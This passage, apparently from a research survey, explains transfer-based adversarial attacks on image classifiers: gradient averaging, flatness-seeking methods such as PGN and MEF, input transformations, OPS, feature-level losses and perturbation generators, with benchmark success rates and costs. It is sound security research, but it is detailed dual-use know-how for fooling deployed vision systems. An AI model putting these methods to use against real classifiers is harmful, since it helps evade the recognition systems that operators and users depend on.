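VMI-FGSM then uses ∇L(x) + V(x) where MI-FGSM uses ∇L(x). (Researchers call V the gradient variance, although it is a difference of means and not a statistical variance.) As Wang and colleagues write the formula, the two copies of ∇L(x) cancel, so the attack follows the average gradient around x instead of the gradient at x itself. If the gradient for some pixel is 2 at x but averages −1 around it, V is −3 and the sum is −1.

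The average success rate in the 2026 test rises to 52.7%, and the gain is largest on vision transformers, the designs least like the surrogate. Against Swin, the success rate rises from 28.1% with MI-FGSM to 53.5%. The method computes N + 1 gradients in each round instead of one.

The result also depends on where the attacker draws the samples. EMI-FGSM draws them along the previous round's gradient direction and averages 54.7%. The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) also averages over random neighbours, but makes smaller changes to pixels whose direction keeps flipping between rounds, and reaches 67.9%.

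### Flat maxima

Developers had found that models generalise better if training ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights leave the loss low. The equivalent for an attack is a flat maximum, an image whose loss on the surrogate stays high when its pixels change slightly.

Flat maxima should transfer better if the victim's loss surface is a slightly displaced copy of the surrogate's. Suppose the surrogate's surface has a sharp peak, where the loss is 10 at the top but 1 two units away, and a plateau, where the loss is 7 in the middle and 6 two units away. Stopping at the peak gives the higher loss on the surrogate. But if the victim's surface is displaced by two units, the image found at the peak has a loss of 1 on the victim, and the image found on the plateau has a loss of 6.

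Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, classified the competing definitions of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness concerns how much the loss differs between x and the points within a distance ξ of it, while first-order flatness concerns how much the gradient differs. For either, an attacker can use the largest difference in the neighbourhood (the worst case) or the mean difference (the average case).

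Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) is a worst-case, zeroth-order attack from 2022. In each round, it searches nearby for the added perturbation that lowers the loss most, then raises the loss at that point. It averages 53.6% in the 2026 test.

Penalising Gradient Norm (PGN), from 2023, maximises L(x) − λ‖∇L(x)‖, the loss minus a penalty for steepness. Differentiating the penalty requires the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which for a picture of 150,528 values is far too large to compute. PGN gets round this with a finite difference. If v is the unit vector that points downhill, the gradient of the objective is ∇L(x) + λHv, where H is the Hessian. And Hv is approximately the change in the gradient over a short step h along v, divided by h. Substituting this gives

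(1 − λ/h) · ∇L(x) + (λ/h) · ∇L(x + hv),

which is a weighted average of two ordinary gradients, one at x and one a short way downhill. PGN computes this at many sampled neighbours and averages the results. It reaches 70.6%, with two gradients for each sampled point.

Qiu and colleagues ran four attacks for 100 rounds on 100 pictures, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, and found a weakness in each family of methods. After success rates stopped rising, successive updates in the worst-case attacks had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.25, and these attacks kept jumping between different low points. In the average-case attacks the similarity was 0.38 to 0.88, which the researchers took as a sign that these attacks had settled too early on a mediocre plateau.

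Their own attack, Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), combines the two. It looks for the small region near x where the *average* loss is lowest and raises the loss there. One round goes roughly like this:

1. Draw random points around the current picture.
2. Shift them towards places where the surrogate's loss is low, using gradients already computed in the previous round with their sign reversed.
3. Compute the gradient at each shifted point and average the results.
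4. Add the average to the momentum and take a signed step.

Step 2 needs no new gradients, so MEF avoids PGN's second gradient at each point. Qiu and colleagues report a success rate 4 points above PGN's with half the computation, and 8 points above it with equal computation. In the test by Wang and colleagues, MEF has an average success rate of 77.5%, the highest of the gradient-based attacks. Against ViT, its rate is 68.4%, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

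Qiu and colleagues first published the sampling method as NCS, which draws 20 points per round by default. At one gradient per point, ten rounds take about 200 gradient evaluations per picture. MEF should need about the same number if it keeps this setting, and PGN should need about 400. NCS draws its points up to 2ε away, twice the distance that the finished picture may move. It can do this because the attacker uses these points only to compute gradients and never submits them to the victim.

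### Altered copies of the picture

Developers reduce overfitting by training on resized, shifted and distorted copies of their images, and an attacker can similarly compute the gradient on altered copies of the picture. Gu and colleagues write the objective as maximising the average of L(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random transformations T. Applying T and then f is like using a slightly different classifier, so each transformation stands in for another surrogate that the attacker doesn't have. T must leave the object recognisable, because otherwise the gradient carries little information about the correct label.

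The methods differ mainly in their choice of T. The averages below are from the test by Wang and colleagues, which added each attack to MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM alone averages 38.3%.

| Attack | What the attacker does in each round | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DIM (diverse inputs) | Resizes the picture at random and pads it back to full size | 49.6% |
| TIM (translation invariance) | Averages over shifted copies | 38.8% |
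| SIM (scale invariance) | Averages over copies with all pixel values rescaled | 47.9% |
| Admix | Blends in a small portion of a picture from another category | 56.6% |
| BSR (block shuffle and rotation) | Cuts the picture into blocks, shuffles and rotates them | 74.0% |

TIM blurs a single gradient to approximate the average gradient over many shifted copies of a picture, so it doesn't have to compute one for each copy. This works because a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted picture much as it does to the original, so the gradient on the shifted copy is nearly a shifted version of the original gradient. The resulting perturbations are smoother, which makes them worse against Swin (19.0%, compared with 28.1% for plain MI-FGSM) but better against DiffPure, the defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model (32.3%, compared with 13.3%). TIM's average doesn't show this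 difference because the losses and gains nearly cancel.

Admix adapts Mixup, which trains models on blends of two images. It adds traces of another image to the input, and the surrogate must still respond to the original object, so the attack can't rely on one narrow set of cues.

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) goes further and destroys the layout of the picture. Different networks rely on different parts of an object, so one may recognise a dog by its muzzle and another by its legs. According to Wang and colleagues, shuffling and rotating the blocks makes the heatmaps of different models, which show the areas that matter for the label, more consistent. The perturbation then has to disturb the whole object. The success of BSR and of attacks that warp parts of the picture suggests that local changes diversify the gradient more than resizing or shifting the whole picture.

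### OPS and the price of more samples

The attack with the highest untargeted score in this part of the test, at 91.2%, combines transformed copies with random neighbours. Guo and colleagues call it OPS, for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation. In each round the attacker:

1. computes the gradient at the current picture;
2. draws Nₑ random perturbations, some as small as half the budget and some as large as three times the budget;
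3. adds each perturbation to the picture, applies Nₚ randomly chosen transformations to the result, and computes a gradient for each;
4. averages all Nₑ · Nₚ + 1 gradients, adds the average to the momentum and takes a signed step.

The transformations include common training augmentations, SIM's rescaling and DIM's resizing, applied one at a time or in chains of up to four.

Over T rounds this takes T · (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1) gradient evaluations. With the default of 10 rounds and five of each kind of sample, that comes to 260 per picture. With 30 of each, it is 9,010. Guo and colleagues measured what the additional computation buys, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the victim:

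| Samples of each kind | Gradients per picture | Success against ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 260 | 58.7% |
| 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 15 | 2,260 | 74.6% |
| 20 | 4,010 | 75.3% |
| 25 | 6,260 | 75.0% |
| 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

Going from 260 to 1,010 gradients adds 12.5 points, and the next 8,000 add only 5.1. With very little compute, DIM has a higher success rate than OPS for the same running time, because OPS's few random draws may not include DIM's resizing, the most useful transformation in the set.

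Wang and colleagues leave the detailed settings of each attack to their published code, so the 91.2% could reflect anywhere from 260 gradients to thousands. The scores suggest a heavy setting. In tests by Guo and colleagues, OPS beat L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to combine, by 7.1 points against ViT at the default setting and by 24.7 points at the heaviest. The gap is 27.4 points in the 2026 test, which uses a different surrogate.

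However, OPS keeps some of its lead when the number of gradients is similar. In tests by Guo and colleagues, OPS with 260 gradients scored 58.7% against ViT, while NCS with about 200 scored 43.3%. Against Swin, OPS scored 82.1% and NCS 74.8%.

### Losses on features, and changed backpropagation

Several attacks also keep the same search method but replace the loss on the surrogate's final output with one on its features, the numbers that an intermediate layer computes from the picture. Different classifiers may draw the boundaries between labels differently but still rely on similar edges, textures and object parts. A perturbation that disrupts these features should therefore transfer to other classifiers better than one fitted to the surrogate's last layer.

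The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from an adversarial example made by another method. It picks a layer and increases the difference between the altered picture's features at that layer and the original's. ILA treats all features alike, while the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) first works out which ones matter. FIA masks random parts of the picture several times, computes the gradient with respect to the features each time, and averages the gradients. Features of the object tend to keep a large gradient whatever the mask hides, while the effect of accidental details averages out. FIA then minimises the sum of the features, each weighted by its average gradient.

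In the 2026 test, ILA and FIA score 68.7% and 71.2% against VGG-16, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. Against ViT they score slightly below MI-FGSM, at 12.8% and 12.6%, and their averages over all thirteen victims are within three points of its average. ResNet-50 seems to share different features with another convolutional network than with a transformer. Better feature weights help a great deal: the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), which separates features specific to the surrogate from those that other models probably share, averages about 71% and reaches 52.7% against ViT.

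The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) and linear backpropagation (LinBP) change how gradients propagate back through the surrogate but leave its weights and outputs the same.

SGM exploits the design of residual networks such as ResNet-50. Each block computes z + F(z), where F is the main branch and a shortcut carries the input z around it. The gradient through the block is therefore 1 + F′, where the 1 comes from the shortcut. SGM gives the shortcuts more weight, in effect by using 1 + γF′ with γ below 1. With γ = 0.5, a route through the main branches of ten blocks keeps about a thousandth of its original weight (0.5¹⁰), while the route through ten shortcuts keeps all of it. The attack therefore relies less on long chains of processing that are specific to this surrogate.

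LinBP changes how the gradient passes back through ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero inside a network. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever ReLU has output zero, but LinBP lets all of it through, as if the layer were linear. This recalls Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of transfer, which holds that the linear part of their behaviour is what networks have in common.

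SGM averages 46.5% and LinBP 46.6%, about 8 points more than MI-FGSM with the same number of gradients. LinBP's gain is mostly on convolutional networks. It raises success against VGG-16 to 87.7%, but against the transformer PiT it scores 22.7%, almost the same as MI-FGSM's 22.5%. A later attack, BPA, averages 66.5%. It replaces the derivative of ReLU with that of a smooth function and makes a similar change to max-pooling layers.

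### Scores and costs compared

The table lists gradient evaluations per picture over ten rounds, or one round for FGSM. The last column leaves out the surrogate, ResNet-50, which nearly every iterative attack here fools on at least 97% of pictures.

| Attack | Gradients per picture | Average, all 13 victims | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7% | 21.7% |
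| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| SGM | 10 | 46.5% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | 10 | 46.6% | 42.1% |
| DIM | 10 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 10 × (N + 1) | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN | about 400 | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| BSR | 10 × number of copies | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| MEF | about 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 260 to 9,010 | 91.2% | 90.4% |

Adding momentum and random resizing to I-FGSM more than doubles its success rate on unseen models, using only ten gradients per image. Further gains take more computation. Computing even thousands of gradients for one image is practical on a single graphics card, but doing the same for a million images requires billions.

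The gains are also uneven across victims. On the adversarially trained model, MEF scores 47.6% and OPS 60.9%, compared with 39.7% for I-FGSM.

Attackers can combine these methods, but the benefits overlap on undefended models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NCS fools ResNet-50 on 88.2% of pictures, and adding DIM raises this only to 90.3%. Combining methods helps much more against defended models. Against a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples, TIM alone succeeds 20.4% of the time and NCS alone 51.9%, while the two together reach 72.9%.

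### Whether flatness explains transfer

MEF and PGN both seek flat maxima and both transfer well, which has encouraged the view that flatness is the reason. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, supports this view only with experiments and acknowledges that a theory is missing.

Qiu and colleagues later proved that improving zeroth-order, average-case flatness reduces the discrepancy between models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a similar result, that flatness on the surrogates improves transfer if the attacker also controls the shift between surrogates and victim. Tests that removed parts of the attack's objective showed that the flatness term helped.

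An adversarial example needs a high loss as well as a flat region around it. An unaltered picture that the surrogate classifies with confidence usually sits in a very flat region, where the loss is close to zero in almost every direction, but it doesn't cause a misclassification. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) notes that high loss and flatness can conflict. Many "flatness" attacks maximise the average loss over a neighbourhood, which can rise without the region becoming any flatter, so a better score from such an attack is weak evidence about flatness.

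Some results also don't fit a simple flatness account. Qiu and colleagues write the same objective for PGN and an earlier attack, Gradient Norm Penalty (GNP), but PGN averages 70.6% in the 2026 test and GNP 43.6%, so the objective alone doesn't explain how well they transfer. One clear difference is that PGN samples many neighbours. RAP explicitly searches for flat regions, yet with Inception-v3 as the surrogate it fools an adversarially trained Inception-v3 on only 16.3% of pictures. VNI, which combines variance tuning with Nesterov momentum and has no flatness term, manages 44.4%. BSR, which only shuffles and rotates blocks, beats PGN.

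The strongest of these attacks all average the gradient over many altered versions of the picture. Averaging cancels the part of the gradient that is specific to one surrogate at one point. An attack that follows an averaged gradient also tends to end up in a flat region, even if it wasn't designed to seek one. Flatness may therefore mostly accompany transfer. This explanation isn't proven, but it fits the 2026 scores better than the view that flatness causes transfer. A proper test would compare pictures that have the same loss on the surrogate and were made with the same amount of averaging, but differ in flatness.

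More recent work has refined the idea of flatness. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) combines two orders of information about the loss to avoid regions whose flatness is misleading. Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, also measure the shape of the loss surface along the path from the current picture to a local minimum of the loss, and penalise low-loss points on that path. Both papers report better transfer than earlier attacks. The need for these refinements suggests that flatness was at best an incomplete explanation of transfer.

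### The data behind the surrogate

None of these attacks requires training a classifier, and most need only the image to be attacked and a downloaded surrogate. Admix also needs a few images from other categories. Some of the more elaborate transformation attacks train a small network to choose or apply the transformations.

The surrogate, however, has nearly always been trained on the victim's dataset, including in the 2026 test and those by Qiu and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. In *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that this dataset is available, and add that training a surrogate is expensive.

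Testing a perturbation on other ImageNet classifiers can show that it no longer depends on the quirks of ResNet-50, but not whether it depends on patterns that every model learns from ImageNet. Tests for overfitting have the same limit when the test set comes from the same source as the training data. They can reveal whether a model has memorised individual examples, but not whether it has learned patterns peculiar to that source. The theoretical guarantee of transfer in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* holds only when the shift between surrogate and victim is under control, and different training data is an obvious source of shift.

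*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* also tests its attack on Baidu's cloud image-recognition service. Like the earlier test on Clarifai, this is closer to a real attack, but it can't show how much the attack's success depends on shared training data.

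## 2017 to 2022: Generators trained on the victim's dataset, then on other images

Generation-based attacks can depend on the victim's training data in two ways. The surrogate has usually been trained on it, as in most optimisation-based attacks, and the attacker also needs images to train the generator. Early generation-based attacks used the victim's dataset to train both the surrogate and the generator. In 2019, researchers showed that the generator could be trained on paintings or comics instead, but their best results still came from surrogates trained on the victim's dataset.

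### How the attacker trains a generator

Most generators in this section have the same design as networks that turn one kind of picture into another. They shrink the picture, process it in a series of residual blocks and enlarge it again, so the output has the same size as the input. The attacker passes batches of pictures through such a network, forces the output into the budget and backpropagates the surrogate's loss, changing only the generator's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for these weights is a product of three factors:

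∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂G · ∂G/∂θ,

where x′ is the altered picture, G the generator's output and θ its weights. I-FGSM uses the first factor to move the pixels of one picture, whereas here it moves weights that all pictures share. A change to the weights that helps with one picture and hurts with others tends to cancel out, so the generator settles on patterns that work on many pictures. This may help transfer in the same way as averaging gradients over altered copies of a picture, though that is only an analogy.

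Scaling and clipping are two common ways to keep the generator's output within the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the generator changes three pixels by 20, −5 and 2. Scaling shrinks the whole perturbation until its largest entry fits, which gives 10, −2.5 and 1. Clipping reduces only the change that exceeds the limit, which gives 10, −5 and 2. Clipping uses more of the budget, but a pixel beyond the limit passes no gradient back to the generator, because a small change in the output there doesn't alter the picture.

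### GAP

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained two forms of generator, both known as GAP. The image-dependent form outputs a perturbation for each image, and the universal form turns fixed random noise into a single perturbation for all images. Both scale their output to fit the perturbation budget.

For an untargeted attack, the generator minimises −log H, where H is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the correct label. Poursaeed and colleagues chose the logarithm because it gave good results. One likely benefit is that it changes how much each picture counts. If the surrogate gives the correct label a probability p, the gradient of H with respect to the raw score (logit) of the correct class has size 1 − p. For a single picture, taking the logarithm divides this by H:

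| Probability of the correct label | Gradient with H | Gradient with log H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

Plain cross-entropy gives almost no weight to the pictures that the surrogate classifies confidently, although these are the ones that the generator can't yet alter successfully. The logarithm gives them the most weight. The researchers also tried pulling each picture towards the class that the surrogate rated least likely, which worked about as well.

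They measured the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures whose label changed. Later papers on generators call this the fooling rate, although it counts every picture and not only those that fool the surrogate. At a budget of 10, the results were:

| Surrogate, also used as the victim | Image-dependent | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.8% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | 84.1% | 80.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 98.3% | 82.7% |

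On VGG-16, one fixed perturbation did better than perturbations made for each image. An image-dependent generator could match the fixed perturbation by producing the same pattern every time, so its worse result must come from training. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their image-dependent generators converged to simple patterns that work on most images.

These figures come from testing each generator on the model it was trained against, so they don't measure transfer. Poursaeed and colleagues measured transfer using universal perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The one trained against VGG-16 changed 89.6% of labels on VGG-19, a very similar network, but only 52.2% on ResNet-152. The one trained against ResNet-152 changed only about 31% of labels on either VGG model. Training against both VGG models together, by adding their losses, raised the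 rate on ResNet-152 to 54.1%, about two points higher than training against VGG-16 alone.

GAP could also target a chosen class. Its success rate, averaged over ten target classes, was 89.1% with image-dependent perturbations and 52.0% with universal ones, using Inception-v3 as both surrogate and victim. Generators whose targeted perturbations transfer to unseen models came later, as in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021).

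All the classifiers in these tests were trained on ImageNet. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reports that GAP's generator was also trained on ImageNet images.

### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained the generator together with a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell altered pictures from real ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* identifies this as the difference between their attack, AdvGAN, and an earlier generator called P-ATN. AdvGAN's loss has three parts:

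L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- L_adv is the surrogate's loss for the chosen target class.
- L_GAN is the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real. The discriminator learns to raise this value and the generator learns to lower it.
- L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), which penalises a perturbation only if its overall size exceeds c.

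On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, the generator trained with the full loss succeeded on 98.3% of pictures. Without the discriminator the rate was 91.1%, and with a plain penalty on perturbation size, as in the earlier generator, it was 86.2%. Poursaeed and colleagues had tried adding a discriminator's loss to their universal generator on ImageNet and got worse results. The discriminator's benefit may therefore depend on the dataset or the form of attack.

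Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the victim's weights to train the generator but not afterwards. In the test most relevant to transfer, they built attacks on an undefended model and applied them to versions of that model trained on adversarial examples. AdvGAN beat both FGSM and a slower optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its success rates were still low, at 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. AdvGAN also won a public contest to attack a robust MNIST model without its weights, although the model still classified 92.76% of the altered digits correctly.

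For victims with hidden weights, Xiao and colleagues combined transfer with queries. Their attacker sends images to the victim, trains a local copy on its outputs and then trains the generator against the copy. In the static version, the copy is trained only once. In the dynamic version, the attacker repeatedly improves the generator against the current copy, sends the new adversarial examples to the victim, adds the outputs to the copy's training data and retrains the copy.

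| Victim | Dataset | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static version did much better on model C than on A and B, probably because the copy had model C's architecture. Once the copy is finished, the static version is a transfer attack, much like the one Papernot and colleagues built on a substitute. The dynamic version keeps querying the victim throughout training, so its success rates are weak evidence of transfer.

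The generator, the copy and the victim all used images from the same dataset, either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the victim's training data. They say in one passage that the copy's images did not overlap with the victim's, and in a later one that they did not overlap with AdvGAN's. Either way, the attacker has fresh images from the victim's dataset, which Suya and colleagues would classify as complete overlap.

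### Paintings, comics and X-rays

Naseer and colleagues tested whether a generator must be trained on the kind of images the victim was trained on. They trained generators for ten passes over about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, then used these generators to alter ImageNet photographs.

A painting has no correct ImageNet label, so the attacker uses the surrogate's predicted class as y and trains the generator to push the surrogate's prediction away from y.

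Naseer and colleagues changed the loss as well. Let a be the surrogate's raw scores for the clean picture and a′ its raw scores for the altered one. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on a′. Their relativistic cross-entropy depends on the difference:

RCE = −log( e^(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k e^(a′_k − a_k) ).

The loss is high when altering the picture greatly lowers the original class's score relative to the other classes' scores. The gradient with respect to the original class's score on the altered picture is r − 1, where r is the fraction inside the logarithm. With ordinary cross-entropy it is p′ − 1, where p′ is the surrogate's probability for that class on the altered picture.

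In an example with three classes, the clean picture scores 8, 2 and 0, and the first class is the original answer:

| Scores for the altered picture | Size of gradient, ordinary cross-entropy | Size of gradient, relativistic |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 (no effect yet) | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| 3, 4, 0 (already misclassified) | 0.73 | 0.999 |

Naseer and colleagues argue that larger gradients make training more efficient and the attack stronger. This can't be the whole explanation, because they train with the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so doubling every gradient would hardly change the updates. But the relativistic loss also gives more weight to pictures that the surrogate classifies with confidence, as GAP's logarithm does, and Adam doesn't undo this.

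They also argue that comparing each picture with its own clean version teaches the generator a contrast that doesn't depend on the kind of picture. To test the loss, they trained generators on paintings with a ResNet-152 surrogate and applied them to photographs:

| Victim | Ordinary cross-entropy | Relativistic |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.2% | 87.0% |
| VGG-19 | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 69.3% | 77.8% |
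| DenseNet-121 | 66.5% | 75.2% |

Most of the transfer from paintings to photographs doesn't depend on the relativistic loss. Ordinary cross-entropy already reaches 66% to 79%, and the relativistic loss adds 7 to 9 points.

The generator's attack also doesn't depend much on having the victim's photographs, as long as the surrogate was trained on them. In the next table, all the surrogates and victims were trained on ImageNet, and the perturbation budget is 10. The last row is UAP, an older method that builds one universal perturbation by adding up perturbations for many ImageNet pictures.

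| Images used to build the attack | ResNet-152 surrogate, VGG-16 victim | VGG-16 surrogate, ResNet-152 victim |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.4% | 52.6% |
| Comics | 88.9% | 58.2% |
| Paintings | 87.0% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet (UAP) | 47.0% | 63.4% |

Replacing ImageNet with comics lowers the success rate by 6.5 points in one direction and raises it by 5.6 in the other. The choice of surrogate matters far more. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the older UAP transfers better to ResNet-152 than any of the new generators. The success rates of around 99% that Naseer and colleagues highlight at this budget come from attacks on the surrogate or from transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19.

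At a budget of 16, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a generator trained on paintings fooled three other undefended models on 98.9% to 99.8% of 1,000 pictures. DIM, the iterative attack with random resizing, fooled them on 58.4% to 73.8%. These results date from 2019, and much stronger iterative attacks have appeared since.

Training the generator for longer kept improving transfer to ordinary models but worsened transfer to defended models, which had been trained on adversarial examples. Naseer and colleagues therefore stopped training early when attacking defended models. They also blurred the generator's output slightly before clipping it. With the paintings generator, blurring raised success on a defended Inception-ResNet-v2 from 64.8% to 75.9% and lowered it on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.9% to 93.6%. A real attacker would have to know or guess which kind of victim they faced, and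 would need a defended model of their own to decide when to stop training.

### A surrogate that hadn't learned from ImageNet

In one experiment, Naseer and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet surrogate with ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. This amounts to a no-box setting in which the attacker has neither the victim's dataset nor any model trained on it.

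| Generator's images | VGG-19, budget 10 | ResNet-50, budget 10 | DenseNet-121, budget 10 | ResNet-50, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% | 34.5% |
| None (random noise) | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 25.8% |

The generators still beat random noise, so the attack transfers to some extent without any ImageNet data. But its success rates are far below those with an ImageNet surrogate. When both the surrogate and the generator were trained on X-rays, the attack beat noise by only about 4 points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 at a budget of 10. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% for generators trained on X-rays and about 72% for those trained on comics, but at a budget of 32, twice the usual limit.

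### Separating mid-level features

The losses of GAP, AdvGAN and Naseer and colleagues all use the surrogate's final output, so they depend on its list of classes. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced this with a loss on the features of a middle layer. Their generator, LTP, maximises

‖f_l(x) − f_l(x′)‖²,

the squared distance between the features of the clean picture and those of the altered one at layer l. It needs no labels, not even the surrogate's own answers.

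Nakka and Salzmann chose a middle layer after inspecting what the filters in different networks respond to. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, and disrupting them takes a large perturbation. Filters near the output respond to whole objects and are specific to one network and task. Filters in between respond to textures and similar patterns, and look alike across networks. Nakka and Salzmann also measured the similarity of middle layers with centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, and typically found values above 0.75.

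They also separated the attacker's two sources of data more clearly than earlier work had done, by defining four settings:

| Setting | Surrogate | Generator's images |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | the victim itself | victim's dataset |
| Standard black-box | another model trained on the victim's dataset | victim's dataset |
| Strict black-box | another model trained on the victim's dataset | another dataset |
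| Extreme black-box | a model trained on another dataset | another dataset |

Naseer and colleagues' best results with paintings and comics are in the strict setting, and their ChexNet experiment is in the extreme setting.

Nakka and Salzmann compared GAP, the relativistic attack and LTP with five ImageNet surrogates. They tested each generator on 5,000 ImageNet validation pictures at a budget of 10. Their published averages for comics and paintings include the surrogate itself, while those for ImageNet leave it out. Leaving it out everywhere gives the following averages:

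| Generator's images | GAP | Relativistic attack | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.2 million) | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics (40,000) | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings (80,000) | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |

Replacing 1.2 million ImageNet pictures with 40,000 comics lowers the average success rate of GAP by 2.2 points and of the relativistic attack by 0.7, but raises that of LTP by 1.8. Paintings lower the averages by between 2 and 7 points. On average, GAP transfers nearly as well from comics as from ImageNet, although Poursaeed and colleagues designed it without considering other kinds of image. Results for individual pairs of models vary far more. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, comics lower GAP's success rate from 87.5% to 45.1%. The choice of loss affects the averages more than the choice of training images, since LTP is ahead by at least 10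 points whichever images the generator is trained on.

The number of images doesn't matter much either. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate, all three methods stopped improving at around 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

Attacks succeed less often when the generator is trained on X-rays. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim, LTP's success rate falls from 68.4% for a generator trained on ImageNet to 41.8% for one trained on X-rays. GAP and the relativistic attack both fall from about 53% to 23%. Nakka and Salzmann found that comics and paintings activate the middle layers much as ImageNet photographs do, while X-rays activate them differently. A generator seems to need training images that activate the features it has to disrupt, but those images don't have to come from the victim's dataset.

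Comparing the two papers gives a rough measure of how much the surrogate's training data contributes. Nakka and Salzmann trained the relativistic attack on comics with a DenseNet-121 surrogate trained on ImageNet, and it fooled VGG-16 on 92.0% of images and ResNet-152 on 86.3%. Naseer and colleagues used the same loss, kind of images, budget and architecture, but their DenseNet-121 was trained on X-rays, and their attack fooled VGG-19 on 48.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 33.7%. The gap is about 44 to 53 points, though the victims and test images are not identical. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests of the relativistic attack, training it on comics or paintings instead of ImageNet photographs changed the success rate by at most about 19 points for any pair of surrogate and victim.

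### From ImageNet to birds, cars and aircraft

The attacks described so far train a generator on other images to attack an ImageNet classifier. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) instead trained both the generator and its surrogate on ImageNet, and attacked classifiers for other tasks. They did so because anyone can download ImageNet and models trained on it, while the owner of a deployed classifier is unlikely to reveal its training data.

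Their generator, BIA, minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered pictures' features at a middle layer. This resembles LTP's loss, except that cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the features. Two optional changes address the mismatch between ImageNet and the victim's images:

- Random normalisation changes the brightness and contrast of the training pictures at random before the surrogate processes them. Datasets differ widely in this respect. For example, pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.
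- Domain-agnostic attention averages all the feature maps at the chosen layer and uses the result to weight each position in the picture. A single map may miss an unfamiliar object, but the average usually picks it out.

Zhang and colleagues trained their generator for one pass over ImageNet and tested the attack on nine fine-grained classifiers, of which three distinguish 200 kinds of bird, three distinguish 196 models of car and three distinguish 100 types of aircraft. They report the accuracy left after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The figures are averages with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

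| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| PGD (I-FGSM from a random starting point) | 84.3% |
| DIM | 71.5% |
| Relativistic attack of Naseer and colleagues | 69.9% |
| SSP (iterative, with a loss on features) | 66.5% |
| BIA | 51.1% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 43.2% |
| BIA with domain-agnostic attention | 40.7% |

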